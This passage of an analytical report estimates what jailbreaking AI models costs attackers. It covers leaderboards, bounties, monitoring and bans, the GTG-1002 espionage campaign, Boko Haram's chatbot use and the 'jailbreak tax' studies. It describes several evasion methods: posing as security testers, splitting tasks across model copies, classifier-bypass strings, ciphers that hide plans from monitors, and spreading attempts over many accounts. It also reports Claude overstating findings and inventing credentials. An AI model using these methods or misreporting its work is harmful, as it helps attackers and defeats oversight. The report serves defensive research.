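The automated graders may also have missed some successes. To check them, the researchers had people grade 600 answers by hand. People judged 60 of the biology answers to be successful jailbreaks, and the automated graders missed 20 of those. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only 67%, too low to count as universal. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because the researchers counted ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. But an attack that only just met the threshold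 for universal could easily have been scored below it.

All these prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Someone starting from nothing would have to collect the techniques, write software to combine them, and put together test requests and a way to grade the answers. Outside specialists in weapons and cybersecurity reviewed half of FAR.AI's test requests, a review that few attackers could arrange. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend using their prices to compare models, not to estimate what a real attacker would pay. FAR.AI's announcement adds that they aren't market prices.

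### Rewards that nobody claims

A developer can also offer money to anyone who finds a universal jailbreak. Such a bounty attracts people with different backgrounds who can change their approach as they go. If nobody succeeds, the developer can report how many hours participants spent or how many attempts they made.

Anthropic's early classifier prototype withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of jailbreak attempts. If every hour had the same small chance of success, the calculation behind the leaderboard's minimum price would also show, with 95% confidence, that the average search takes at least 1,000 hours. That seems far longer than the seven hours an expert at the UK institute needed for a different system.

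But the 3,000 hours spent on Anthropic's bounty were more like 183 short searches than one long one. Anthropic invited 405 people, and the 183 who took an active part spent an average of about 16 hours each. Many of them probably began with the same well-known tricks, and what one person learned didn't necessarily help the next. The result is still impressive, because so many people with different ideas failed, but it doesn't show what a small team could do in a year.

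If nobody claims a $15,000 reward for a jailbreak, the jailbreak may be hard to find, or the people best able to find it may have had too little reason to look for it or report it. Finding it could still cost less than $15,000, because people decide whether to take part before they know whether they will succeed. Someone who expects a 10% chance of winning should value the opportunity at $1,500 and would stop after a few days of skilled work. A person who wants to use a jailbreak, or can sell it for more, has no reason to hand it to the developer.

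The number of attempts is even harder to interpret, because a thousand small changes to the same failed request count as a thousand attempts but may explore only one idea. OpenAI's 700,000 hours of computing have a similar drawback, since they measure how hard the company searched. The search did find universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI used to improve its safeguards. The total would be more informative alongside the number of jailbreaks found and how quickly new ones stopped turning up.

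Testers can also fail to find an attack because they stop too early. In 2025, specialists at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They first concluded that nobody could exploit the flaws. After more work, they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time, OpenAI reports. It wasn't a jailbreak, because it took over another person's session and didn't extract forbidden information, but the testers would have recorded the product's defences as sound if they had stopped at their first conclusion.

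### When the measures disagree

GPT-5.5 appears in both the institute's tests and the leaderboard's. The institute's experts found a universal cyber jailbreak for it in about six hours. Timm and colleagues later tried all 1,500 of their attacks on it and found no universal jailbreak in any domain.

Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI had strengthened GPT-5.5's safeguards in the meantime. The two teams also searched differently. The leaderboard's attacks are fixed in advance, while the institute's experts could learn from each refusal. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which can work better against strong defences, because they would have cost too much to run at that scale.

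The same thing happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every round before launch, and the leaderboard found none afterwards. By then OpenAI had mitigated the attacks the institute had reported, so both results can be correct. The leaderboard is good at identifying models with poor safeguards, but a patient expert may still be able to jailbreak a model that passes.

The figure "above $14,200" is therefore a minimum only for someone who draws fixed attacks at random from FAR.AI's collection. If an expert charged $200 an hour, six hours of work would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of that figure. The institute's experts had unusual access, and an outsider might need several times as long, but the outsider could still spend less than $14,200.

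Whether a user needs a jailbreak to get harmful biology answers from GPT-5.6 Sol seems to depend on the test. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, asked the model high-risk biology questions without disguising them. The model refused 66% of them, while the best models in the same test refused more than 90%, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. When Timm and colleagues asked the model 72 biology questions ten times each, it never gave an answer they counted as harmful.

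These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups used different questions and counted different things. SecureBio counted refusals, and a model can avoid refusing while still leaving out anything dangerous. Timm and colleagues counted only detailed answers that would help with the harmful task. But if some of the answers SecureBio received were useful to an attacker, the difficulty of finding a universal jailbreak would not matter for those questions.

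Results also go out of date quickly. In August, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT while its coding product, Codex, continued to use the July version. Both versions had the same safeguards, but training can change how readily a model refuses. Anyone comparing two test results has to check which version each team used, what settings it chose, and whether the developer has since fixed the weaknesses it found. Timm and colleagues, for example, ran most models at high reasoning settings, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak, so a user who picks a lower setting may succeed more easily.

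A newer model isn't necessarily better protected. The expert's attacks found ten universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 no longer had these, but it had about as many jailbreaks as before, or more, in each of the other four domains.

### Applying the measures to inferences about people

These hours and prices all come from tests on weapons and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues argue that a model with weak safeguards in these heavily defended domains probably has weak safeguards elsewhere. In the institute's experience, jailbreaks are often easier to find outside biology, which supports this argument. It is reasonable to expect lower prices for jailbreaks that get a model to make inferences about people, but the size of the difference is unknown.

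The leaderboard's method would also need to change. It estimates what an attacker would pay for a jailbreak that works on at least 75% of a domain's requests, but someone who wants to know who is in a photograph, or where it was taken, needs only one answer. A technique that works on 10% of photographs would fail the leaderboard's test in the first round but could still expose thousands of people.

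A better measure might be the cost of getting one correct answer about one person. If attempts are independent, this is roughly

*cost per correct answer = price per attempt ÷ chance that an attempt gives the correct answer*

In OpenAI's own tests, o3 failed to refuse 5% of adversarial requests to identify a person in a photograph. If each attempt cost $0.02 and had the same 5% chance of getting past the refusal, identifying someone the model can recognise would cost 40 cents on average. The true cost could be much higher, because a model that refuses a request about a photograph once may refuse it every time, and because it won't recognise most private individuals at all.

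An attacker who wants a location may hardly need to search for a jailbreak. In Yang and colleagues' tests, asking in stages got past nearly all of o3's refusals, so the first technique an attacker tried would usually work. Most of the remaining effort would go into checking the answer, since most of the staged answers weren't accurate to within a kilometre. A stalker who already knows which city the person lives in could quickly reject many of the wrong ones.

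## How a safeguard that can be defeated changes attackers' costs

Finding a jailbreak is only part of what an attacker has to do. They must also disguise each request, work out which answers to trust, and keep the company from noticing. They may have to start again if the company bans their account or issues a patch, a change to the safeguards that stops a known jailbreak from working.

A simple formula adds these costs together:

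*total cost = F + n × (u + c + p × R)*

*F* is the cost of finding a jailbreak, and *n* is the number of requests the attacker needs to make. Each request costs *u* to write and send, and its answer costs *c* to check. The chance that a request leads to a ban is *p*, and *R* is the cost of starting again after a ban.

| Part of the cost | When the attacker pays it | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
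| Finding a jailbreak | Once, for as long as it works | Refusal training, classifiers, a wide safety margin |
| Using it | On every request | Classifiers that force the attacker to disguise or split each question |
| Checking answers | Whenever an answer might be wrong | A fallback to a weaker model, but also the model's ordinary mistakes |
| Risk of detection | On every request | Log review, monitoring across requests |
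| Starting again | After each ban or patch | Identity checks, bans on linked accounts, fast patches |

Suppose an expert charges $1,200 to find a jailbreak. Disguising a request takes $1 worth of the attacker's time, and checking the answer takes $5 worth. Each request has a 2% chance of leading to a ban, and getting a new account costs $300. The average cost per request is 1 + 5 + 0.02 × 300 = $12, so a project that needs 200 requests costs an average of 1,200 + 200 × 12 = $3,600, a third of it for the search. Someone with a single question pays an average of $1,212, nearly all of it for the search.

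Doubling the cost of the search would add $1,200 to each total. Doubling the chance of a ban would also add $1,200 to the long project, but only $6 to the single question. Monitoring and bans therefore raise the cost of work that takes many requests, such as developing a weapon, but add little for someone who wants to know where one photograph was taken. The search may also cost that person almost nothing, since asking in stages is often enough.

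The formula includes only money and time. An attacker who lives where the police could arrest them also risks prison, which could matter far more than a $300 account.

### How often monitoring catches an attacker

Monitoring software flags exchanges that look suspicious. If each attempt has a 2% chance of setting off a flag and the attempts are independent, the chance that none of *n* attempts does so is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times:

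*P(no flags) = 0.98ⁿ*

A monitor that misses 98% of harmful attempts will still flag almost everyone who makes 200 of them. An attacker has slightly worse than even odds of going unnoticed after 35 attempts, and about a 1.8% chance after 200. This assumes that the attacker uses one account and that somebody acts on the flag.

Companies have good reason not to ban people after one flag. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in 2,000, about the rate in Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, someone who makes 1,000 harmless requests has a 39% chance of at least one flag but only a 1.4% chance of three or more. Waiting for three flags would spare most of the harmless users who get flagged, but it would also let more attackers through. If staff have time to read only one flag in ten, many more attackers get through.

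| Situation | Chance that the attacker avoids a ban |
|---|---|
| 200 attempts, company acts on the first flag | 1.8% |
| 200 attempts, company waits for three flags | 24% |
| 200 attempts, staff read one flag in ten and act on it | 67% |
| Attacker practises elsewhere and makes only 10 attempts, company acts on the first flag | 82% |

The last row describes an attacker who develops the jailbreak on a different model, perhaps an open one on their own computer, where they can fail as often as they like and no company keeps logs. This works only if the two models share a weakness. The best-defended systems also have classifiers that an open model usually lacks, so the attacker may still need many attempts on the real target.

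An attacker who opens new accounts is flagged just as often but loses less with each flag. If the attacker spreads 200 attempts over 20 accounts, a company that acts on the first flag will ban about four of them, and the attacker can carry on with the rest. To prevent this, the company has to work out that the accounts belong together, for example from a shared payment card or similar requests, and ban them all.

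The 2% figure is invented. Real attempts are also not independent, so some attackers will set off flags straight away and others never will, however many requests they make.

Someone also has to decide what a flag means. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how investigators review suspicious activity, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts and pass on what they learned to improve the safeguards. In a study of attackers' methods, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study included only cases with enough detail to analyse, and nobody outside the company can say what share of all malicious accounts they represent.

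### What detection achieved against GTG-1002

The most detailed account of a company catching a serious attacker is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company's monitoring caught a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, using Claude. The group's targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

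Refusal training did not delay the group for long. The operators got around it by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and telling Claude that it was helping to test defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and sent them to separate copies of the model, so no copy had the full context.

The group seems to have put more work into the software. The group relied mostly on free, standard hacking tools, but its developers had to connect these to Claude and keep track of each attack over several days. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

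The operators in this campaign had to check everything Claude claimed, because it often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It reported passwords and other credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. As far as anyone has reported, these were ordinary model errors and not effects of the safeguards, so the group might have lost just as much time using a version of Claude with no safeguards. Attackers may lose less time to such errors with later models.

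At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second, and this sustained volume eventually triggered detection. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the affected organisations. It also improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

After detection, the group lost its accounts, and the damage was probably limited because the targets could now look for intruders. But detection came too late to prevent the successful intrusions. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams continuing access to some networks, and banning a Claude account doesn't end that access. Ten days is also a long time, because an AI agent can find and exploit a weakness in an afternoon.

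Anthropic can observe only what happens on Claude, so it doesn't know how much time the bans took from the group or whether the group resumed its work elsewhere. The group's tools were mostly standard, so it could presumably have connected them to another company's model.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none involved the more capable and better-defended Fable and Mythos class. The stronger safeguards may have led attackers to use models that were easier to misuse. But attackers also had much less time to misuse Fable 5, which came out only in June, and the count would not include misuse that nobody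 detected.

### Sharing a jailbreak and patching it

Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, everyone else can skip the search until the developer patches it. In the worked example, the cost of the 200-request project falls only from $3,600 to $2,400, because the attacker still has to disguise requests, check answers and replace accounts. The cost of the single question falls from $1,212 to $12. Publication therefore most helps people who would never have paid for a search, including someone with one question about one person.

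Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, found supporters of extremist groups already sharing prompts and links to chatbot conversations on messaging channels. These supporters also worked out together how to get the answers they wanted and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, the German broadcaster DW reports.

Sharing a jailbreak has a drawback for attackers, because the developer can read the forums where it is posted and train on the example. A private jailbreak may keep working for months. Attackers who need access for a long time therefore have a reason to keep quiet, unlike those who want attention or object to safeguards on principle.

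After a patch, the attacker has to pay to find a new jailbreak. A $1,200 jailbreak costs $20 a day if it lasts 60 days and $400 a day if it lasts three. Patching also makes bans more effective. In the worked example, a ban costs the attacker $300 because the old jailbreak still works from a new account. If the company patched the jailbreak every time it banned the account, each ban would cost the attacker $1,500, and the average cost of the 200-request project would rise from $3,600 to $8,400.

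There is little good evidence on how quickly developers patch public jailbreaks. Anthropic's patch for the technique that Amazon's researchers found was effective, but it doesn't show how long developers typically take. There is better evidence that some methods keep working after they become public, including the one used in the UK AI Security Institute's ten-minute jailbreak.

Tests that FAR.AI ran for its leaderboard in 2026 suggest that public jailbreak techniques are still a problem. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes some of the successful jailbreaks as combinations of public techniques that a person could find in about 15 minutes with a search engine. They worked on the two weakest models in July, although other companies were already running defences against every class of attack involved. A new combination of known techniques differs from an old jailbreak that nobody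 has patched, because a developer could block every published example and still be vulnerable to a variation. A company that patches single prompts may therefore have to keep doing so.

Under the software practice called vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw typically tells the developer privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint project with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers how to adapt this practice to AI safeguards. Disclosing a jailbreak this way can shorten the time it is both public and usable, but only when the finder wants to help.

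### How Boko Haram dealt with refusals

Armed groups can also share jailbreaks in person. University of Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in northeast Nigeria. They told her that the group's two main factions had both used chatbots to plan attacks, identify captured equipment and improve weapons. The chatbots included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

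The chatbots sometimes refused, but the former members described these refusals as manageable. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives brought laptops to the camps of the faction aligned with Islamic State and taught selected commanders how to write prompts and get past safeguards. One session reportedly included 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. When a chatbot still refused, the trained users could ask their trainers for help. If a company blocked an account or it became risky to use, they moved to another.

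Both factions also set up specialist units to run the accounts and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots directly, so they passed their questions up to a commander or one of these units and waited for an answer.

The group bore most of the costs in the formula but spread them across many people and questions. A few trainers knew how to get past the safeguards and taught dozens of people, who could then use the same methods for many questions. Someone in the unit routinely replaced accounts. One attacker with the same aims would have had to do all of this alone.

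Not all of the expense was due to safeguards. Commanders who had never used a chatbot would have needed lessons even if it had answered everything, and an armed group has its own reasons for restricting who can go online. We therefore can't tell from the interviews how much less the group would have spent if the models had never refused.

Juelich also did not measure how much the chatbots improved the group's abilities, or test whether its methods would work against the newest safeguards. Her evidence comes from the memories of former members, who may exaggerate or repeat what others told them. They did describe practical gains, including more powerful explosives. "Trial and error can kill you," one former fighter told her, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). "AI gives you accuracy." People who believe this will put up with a good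 deal of inconvenience to get AI's help.

### The people who gave up

GTG-1002 and Boko Haram are both cases of attackers who persisted. Neither account would include someone who asked a chatbot for help with an attack, was refused and dropped the idea, and there is little direct evidence about such people. A company's logs might show that a user sent no more messages after a refusal, but that user may have given up, switched to another chatbot, found the answer with a search engine, or been only idly curious.

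FAR.AI argues in its announcement that an attacker who is refused by one model will probably try several others before giving up. That seems likely for a determined attacker, but FAR.AI offers no data on what attackers do.

Research on internet censorship in China provides some indirect evidence. The Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites, can also be bypassed, using a virtual private network (VPN) that sends a user's traffic through a computer abroad. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) estimates that about 3% of internet users in China regularly paid for such tools, although the tools cost at most $25 a month.

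To find out what would happen if the cost disappeared, the researchers recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing in November 2015. They set aside 331 who already used such tools and randomly chose about two thirds of the rest to receive one free for 18 months. The tool was among the best available, took less than a minute to set up, and then ran automatically. The researchers also encouraged some of these students to read foreign news. They could record which foreign websites the students visited, but not which pages they read on encrypted sites such as Google and Facebook.

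Only 55% of the students who received the tool without encouragement activated it, despite repeated reminders. The low rate probably wasn't just due to students ignoring messages about free gifts, because 86% of 100 randomly chosen students who were given a free account on a Chinese video service activated it within a week. About a quarter of the students who activated the tool didn't use it actively, so around 40% of those who received it were active users.

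These active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly on services such as Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Even with the barrier to news gone, fewer than 5% of them regularly visited foreign news sites. Yang said in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) that researchers had long treated censorship as a matter of supply and needed to consider demand too.

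The encouragement shows that demand can change. It lasted four months and began with newsletters about foreign news sites, which had little effect on what students read. Students then received four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that they could find on the Chinese edition of the New York Times. Average reading time among those who had activated the tool rose to 5.6 minutes a week, and much of the increase lasted after the payments stopped. At the end of the experiment, about 23% of the encouraged students paid a discounted $4.50 a month to keep the tool. About 21% of the others intended to renew, probably for social media and entertainment.

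Chen and Yang's experiment is often a better guide to curious users of AI than to determined ones. Their students were bright and used to technology, yet most didn't bother with a free tool for reading things that held little interest for them. A refusal should likewise stop many people who are only mildly curious about what a chatbot is withholding. But the experiment also suggests that we may overestimate how much a barrier prevents. Most of the students avoided foreign news even when the barrier was removed, and many people who accept a refusal would probably have done nothing with the answer.

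The quizzes are relevant to more serious users. Students' habits changed only after they had used one of the news sites, not when they were told the sites existed. A determined user, by definition, has already decided that a chatbot is worth the trouble. The trainers who visited Boko Haram's camps may have had a similar effect to the quizzes, by showing commanders that a chatbot was worth the trouble as well as how to get past its refusals.

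### When a barrier teaches people to get past it

People behave differently when a barrier takes away something they use every day. On September 29, 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) tracked continued use through posts tagged with a location in mainland China. The average number of people in the sample posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, about 53% of the earlier figure. Anyone still posting from the mainland must have found a way around the block.

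Many of them had apparently learned how to get past the firewall that day. VPN Express, an app for doing so, went from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China overnight. The rate of Twitter sign-ups from mainland China rose by more than 600%, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. The new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes at first, but within days they were mentioning the Hong Kong protests about as often as existing users. Views of blocked political pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia also rose sharply.

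The protests could have caused some of this interest, but they had begun three days earlier without much effect on Twitter use in the mainland, and Twitter use didn't jump in Hong Kong, where there was no block. The location tags are weaker evidence, because few people use them and those who do may not be typical. The app rankings don't depend on tags, and they changed on the same day.

Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People learned to get past the firewall to keep using Instagram, and the same tool then gave them access to everything else it blocked. They expect the effect mainly when a block is sudden, when people have no good substitute, and when they are unlikely to be punished for getting around it. They don't conclude that censorship usually fails. They estimate that before the Instagram block, Hong Kong had about 65 times as many daily Twitter users per internet user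 as the mainland, where getting past the firewall took only modest time and money. When China blocked Instagram, nearly half of its users in China stopped posting.

Crises can have a similar effect by making people want information more. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that the pandemic led more people in China to get around the firewall.

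The comparison with AI is loose, because a VPN opens nearly every blocked website, while a narrow jailbreak opens only one topic. A gateway effect would require something closer to a universal jailbreak, or at least the habit of looking for jailbreaks. AI users also have more substitutes than Instagram users had. Someone whose chatbot starts refusing harmless questions can switch to a competitor in a minute, which is easier than learning to defeat a classifier. Anthropic also passes blocked requests to a weaker model, which is another substitute, since most people with an ordinary biology question will accept a slightly worse answer.

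Still, the risk gives developers a reason to avoid sudden, broad restrictions on things that many people do every day, which may include locating photographs. If a chatbot that had always helped people sort their holiday pictures began refusing to name any place, some of them would find out that asking in smaller steps still works. The same method would work just as well on a stranger's photographs.

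## What an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak

An attacker who gets past a safeguard may still gain nothing useful, because the jailbroken model may give a wrong answer, or a correct one that the attacker could have found with a search engine. The attacker's gain depends on how good the answers are, how wide a range of requests the jailbreak works for, and how much more the attacker can do with the model than without it (the uplift).

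*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) argues that researchers systematically overestimate the success of jailbreaks, because elaborate attacks add a lot of noise to the model's answers, which often drift from what the attacker wanted to know. The paper sorts responses to attempted jailbreaks into five kinds: refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and real successes.

### How much accuracy a jailbreak costs

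It is hard to measure how much a jailbreak lowers the quality of an answer about weapons, because only an expert can tell whether bomb-making instructions would work, and outsiders rarely have an unprotected version of the model for comparison. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by using harmless questions with known answers and making the models treat them as forbidden.

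The researchers used 1,000 school maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and some harder competition maths. They gave some models a standing instruction to refuse questions on the subject being tested, and trained others further to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing refusals and reworded the maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers.

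The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

*jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy without safeguards*

The calculation leaves out questions that the jailbroken model still refused, so it measures only the quality of the answers an attacker gets.

The largest relative drop in accuracy was 91%. Without safeguards, Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. After a jailbreak in which a second AI model kept rewriting the request until Llama complied, Llama got only about 8% of its answers right. Rewriting can remove details needed to solve the problem, so the researchers also tested a version in which they told the second model to change only the text around the question.

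The wrong answers could look convincing. The model correctly answered 20 kilograms to a problem about two workers' earnings from shipping cargo, but refused the same problem when it was reworded to be about smuggled drugs. When jailbroken, it explained its reasoning in detail, made a mistake partway through and answered 7.

Other jailbreaks reduced accuracy only slightly. One filled the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions, although it often failed to get an answer at all. Another used further training to undo the refusals. An attack's success rate was a poor guide to how much it reduced accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy, even with attacks that got an answer more than 99% of the time. Accuracy didn't consistently fall more on harder maths problems than on easy ones.

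Nikolić and colleagues also compared three sizes of Llama and found that jailbreaks reduced the largest model's accuracy about as much as that of the smaller ones. If that had held for later models, developers could have expected many jailbreaks to keep making answers less accurate.

### Newer models lose less

It did not hold for Anthropic's more recent models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards for its bug bounty or for the British and American government institutes. Nineteen used a cipher.

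Researchers at Anthropic tested jailbreaks on harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer, such as telling the model to decode the message first, and kept the best result, as a sensible attacker would. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, with no limit on how long it could reason, lost 7.7%.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, no jailbreak | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, no jailbreak | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
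|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Virology (VCT) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Planning DNA cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |

Most of the loss for Opus 4.6 came from the cloning test, which has long questions that take several steps of reasoning. Its average loss on the other four tests was about 3.5%. Even when jailbroken, it did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker who jailbreaks the strongest model therefore still gets better answers than they would from a model released the previous year.

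This is partly because stronger models are better at reading ciphers. In transcripts from three of the models, the researchers found that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, so Haiku 4.5 could only guess at the answers to questions written in them.

The two studies disagree less than the gap between 91% and 7.7% suggests. The first figure is for the most damaging attack on one test, and the second is an average over 28 attacks and five tests. The maths problems also weren't multiple choice, so an impaired model got almost none of them right. On a test with four options, a model that guesses still gets about a quarter right. If it would normally score 90%, guessing alone would limit its measured tax to 72%.

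The attacks also differed. The 91% loss came from letting another model rewrite the request, whereas all the attacks Zhu and colleagues tested put the question into a fixed template. The question was sometimes in code, but a model that could read the code still had the complete question.

These differences can't explain the improvement from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, because both models faced the same attacks and questions. It is less clear why the largest Llama did no better than the smaller ones. Perhaps none of the Llama models was good enough. The largest scored 82.8% on its biosecurity questions without a jailbreak, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the later study, scored 82.2% on questions from the same collection. The largest Llama may therefore have been only about as capable as Haiku 4.5.

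Even an older model could keep its abilities under the right jailbreak. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), a jailbreak did not reduce Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on 20 benign chemistry tasks.

### Whether worse answers protect anyone

The average of 7.7% includes many jailbreaks that no longer work. Zhu and colleagues tested each jailbreak on 25 harmful biology requests against Anthropic's current classifiers, which blocked most of the jailbreaks almost every time. Some complicated ciphers got between 52% and 92% of the requests past the classifiers but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

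Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's automated search, had neither drawback. It got 92% to 100% of the requests past the classifiers, and the three models they protect lost less than 5% of their accuracy. The method adds a string of text that gets the request past the classifier but leaves the question unchanged, so the model can ignore the addition and answer normally. The strings that worked best against the classifier did no more damage to the answers than the others.

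The jailbreak tax therefore mostly affects attackers who rely on cruder disguises. Those who can afford an automated search, or who get the resulting jailbreak from someone else, lose very little answer quality.

A small loss of accuracy can still matter in a project with many steps. Suppose an attacker needs ten correct answers in a row, and the model would get each one right 90% of the time without a jailbreak. If the errors are independent, the jailbreak tax changes the chance of getting all ten right as follows.

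| Accuracy lost to the jailbreak | Chance that one answer is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| 2% (Boundary Point Jailbreaking on Opus 4.6) | 88% | 28% |
| 7.7% (average for Opus 4.6) | 83% | 16% |
| 33.1% (average for Haiku 4.5) | 60% | 0.6% |

An attacker can improve the odds of getting correct answers by asking each question several times or testing the answers. Testing computer code is quick because the attacker can just run it, but testing a laboratory procedure can take weeks. Wrong answers therefore protect better against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, at least while the attacker can't tell which ones are wrong.

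The performance loss may also be larger when the model carries out a long task by itself. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues tested a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training on 30 open-ended biology tasks that involved searching the web and delegating work to other copies of the model. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%. Ordinary Opus 4.6 had lost about 11% on the multiple-choice questions.

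The agent had to keep its work in cipher, since a monitor would easily spot a long plan for a weapon in plain English. But it kept slipping back into ordinary language, and even with the cipher it used most consistently, about a quarter of its turns were readable. The 40% loss is therefore not a reliable estimate for a skilled attacker, who might lose less by finding a better way to adapt the jailbreak, or lose more by having to stay in cipher throughout.

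Degraded answers can count as some protection when a developer has measured the loss in quality for a particular model, jailbreak and task. Developers can't safely assume that loss in advance, because it shrinks as models improve and they don't control which jailbreak an attacker will choose. The loss is therefore smallest for the models that could do the most harm. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on it when arguing that a leading model is safe to release. Their advice is more credible than usual because they are Anthropic researchers, and Anthropic would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

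### Rating what a jailbreak unlocks

An accurate answer doesn't help an attacker who already had it. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that tries to account for this. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies because developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scores each jailbreak on four axes.

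| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (uplift) | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth of capability gain | One technique works for many kinds of attack | It works on only one software flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
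| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months, or a trusted finder keeps it secret |

The sum of the scores determines one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

Capability gain matters more than the other axes because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. The score also depends on the quality of the model's output. If a jailbroken model produces a hundred supposed flaws and only three are real, an attacker needs expertise to pick out the real ones, so the capability gain score is lower. The scale counts skill at handling AI models separately, under ease of weaponization.

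*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples for both ends of its jailbreak scale. The lowest rating, CJS-0, applies to a jailbreak that gets a model to repeat a textbook demonstration of a common attack on website databases. The highest, CJS-4, applies to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack.

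A third example shows how the same output can move between severity levels over time. In December 2021, the public learned of Log4Shell, a critical flaw in logging software that a vast number of companies used. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw. The jailbreak would have been severe in 2021, when, Anthropic assumes, no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every security scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

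On this scale, a jailbreak can become harmless without anyone fixing it. A harmless jailbreak could also become dangerous if a developer puts a much stronger model behind the same classifiers. Each score therefore needs a date and has to be recalculated when the models change.

Adding up the four scores can underrate a jailbreak that reveals one devastating flaw and nothing else, because it scores nothing for breadth. The draft therefore treats the total as a minimum. Assessors can't lower the level, but they can raise it if a single output is dangerous enough, if nobody can fix the weakness soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

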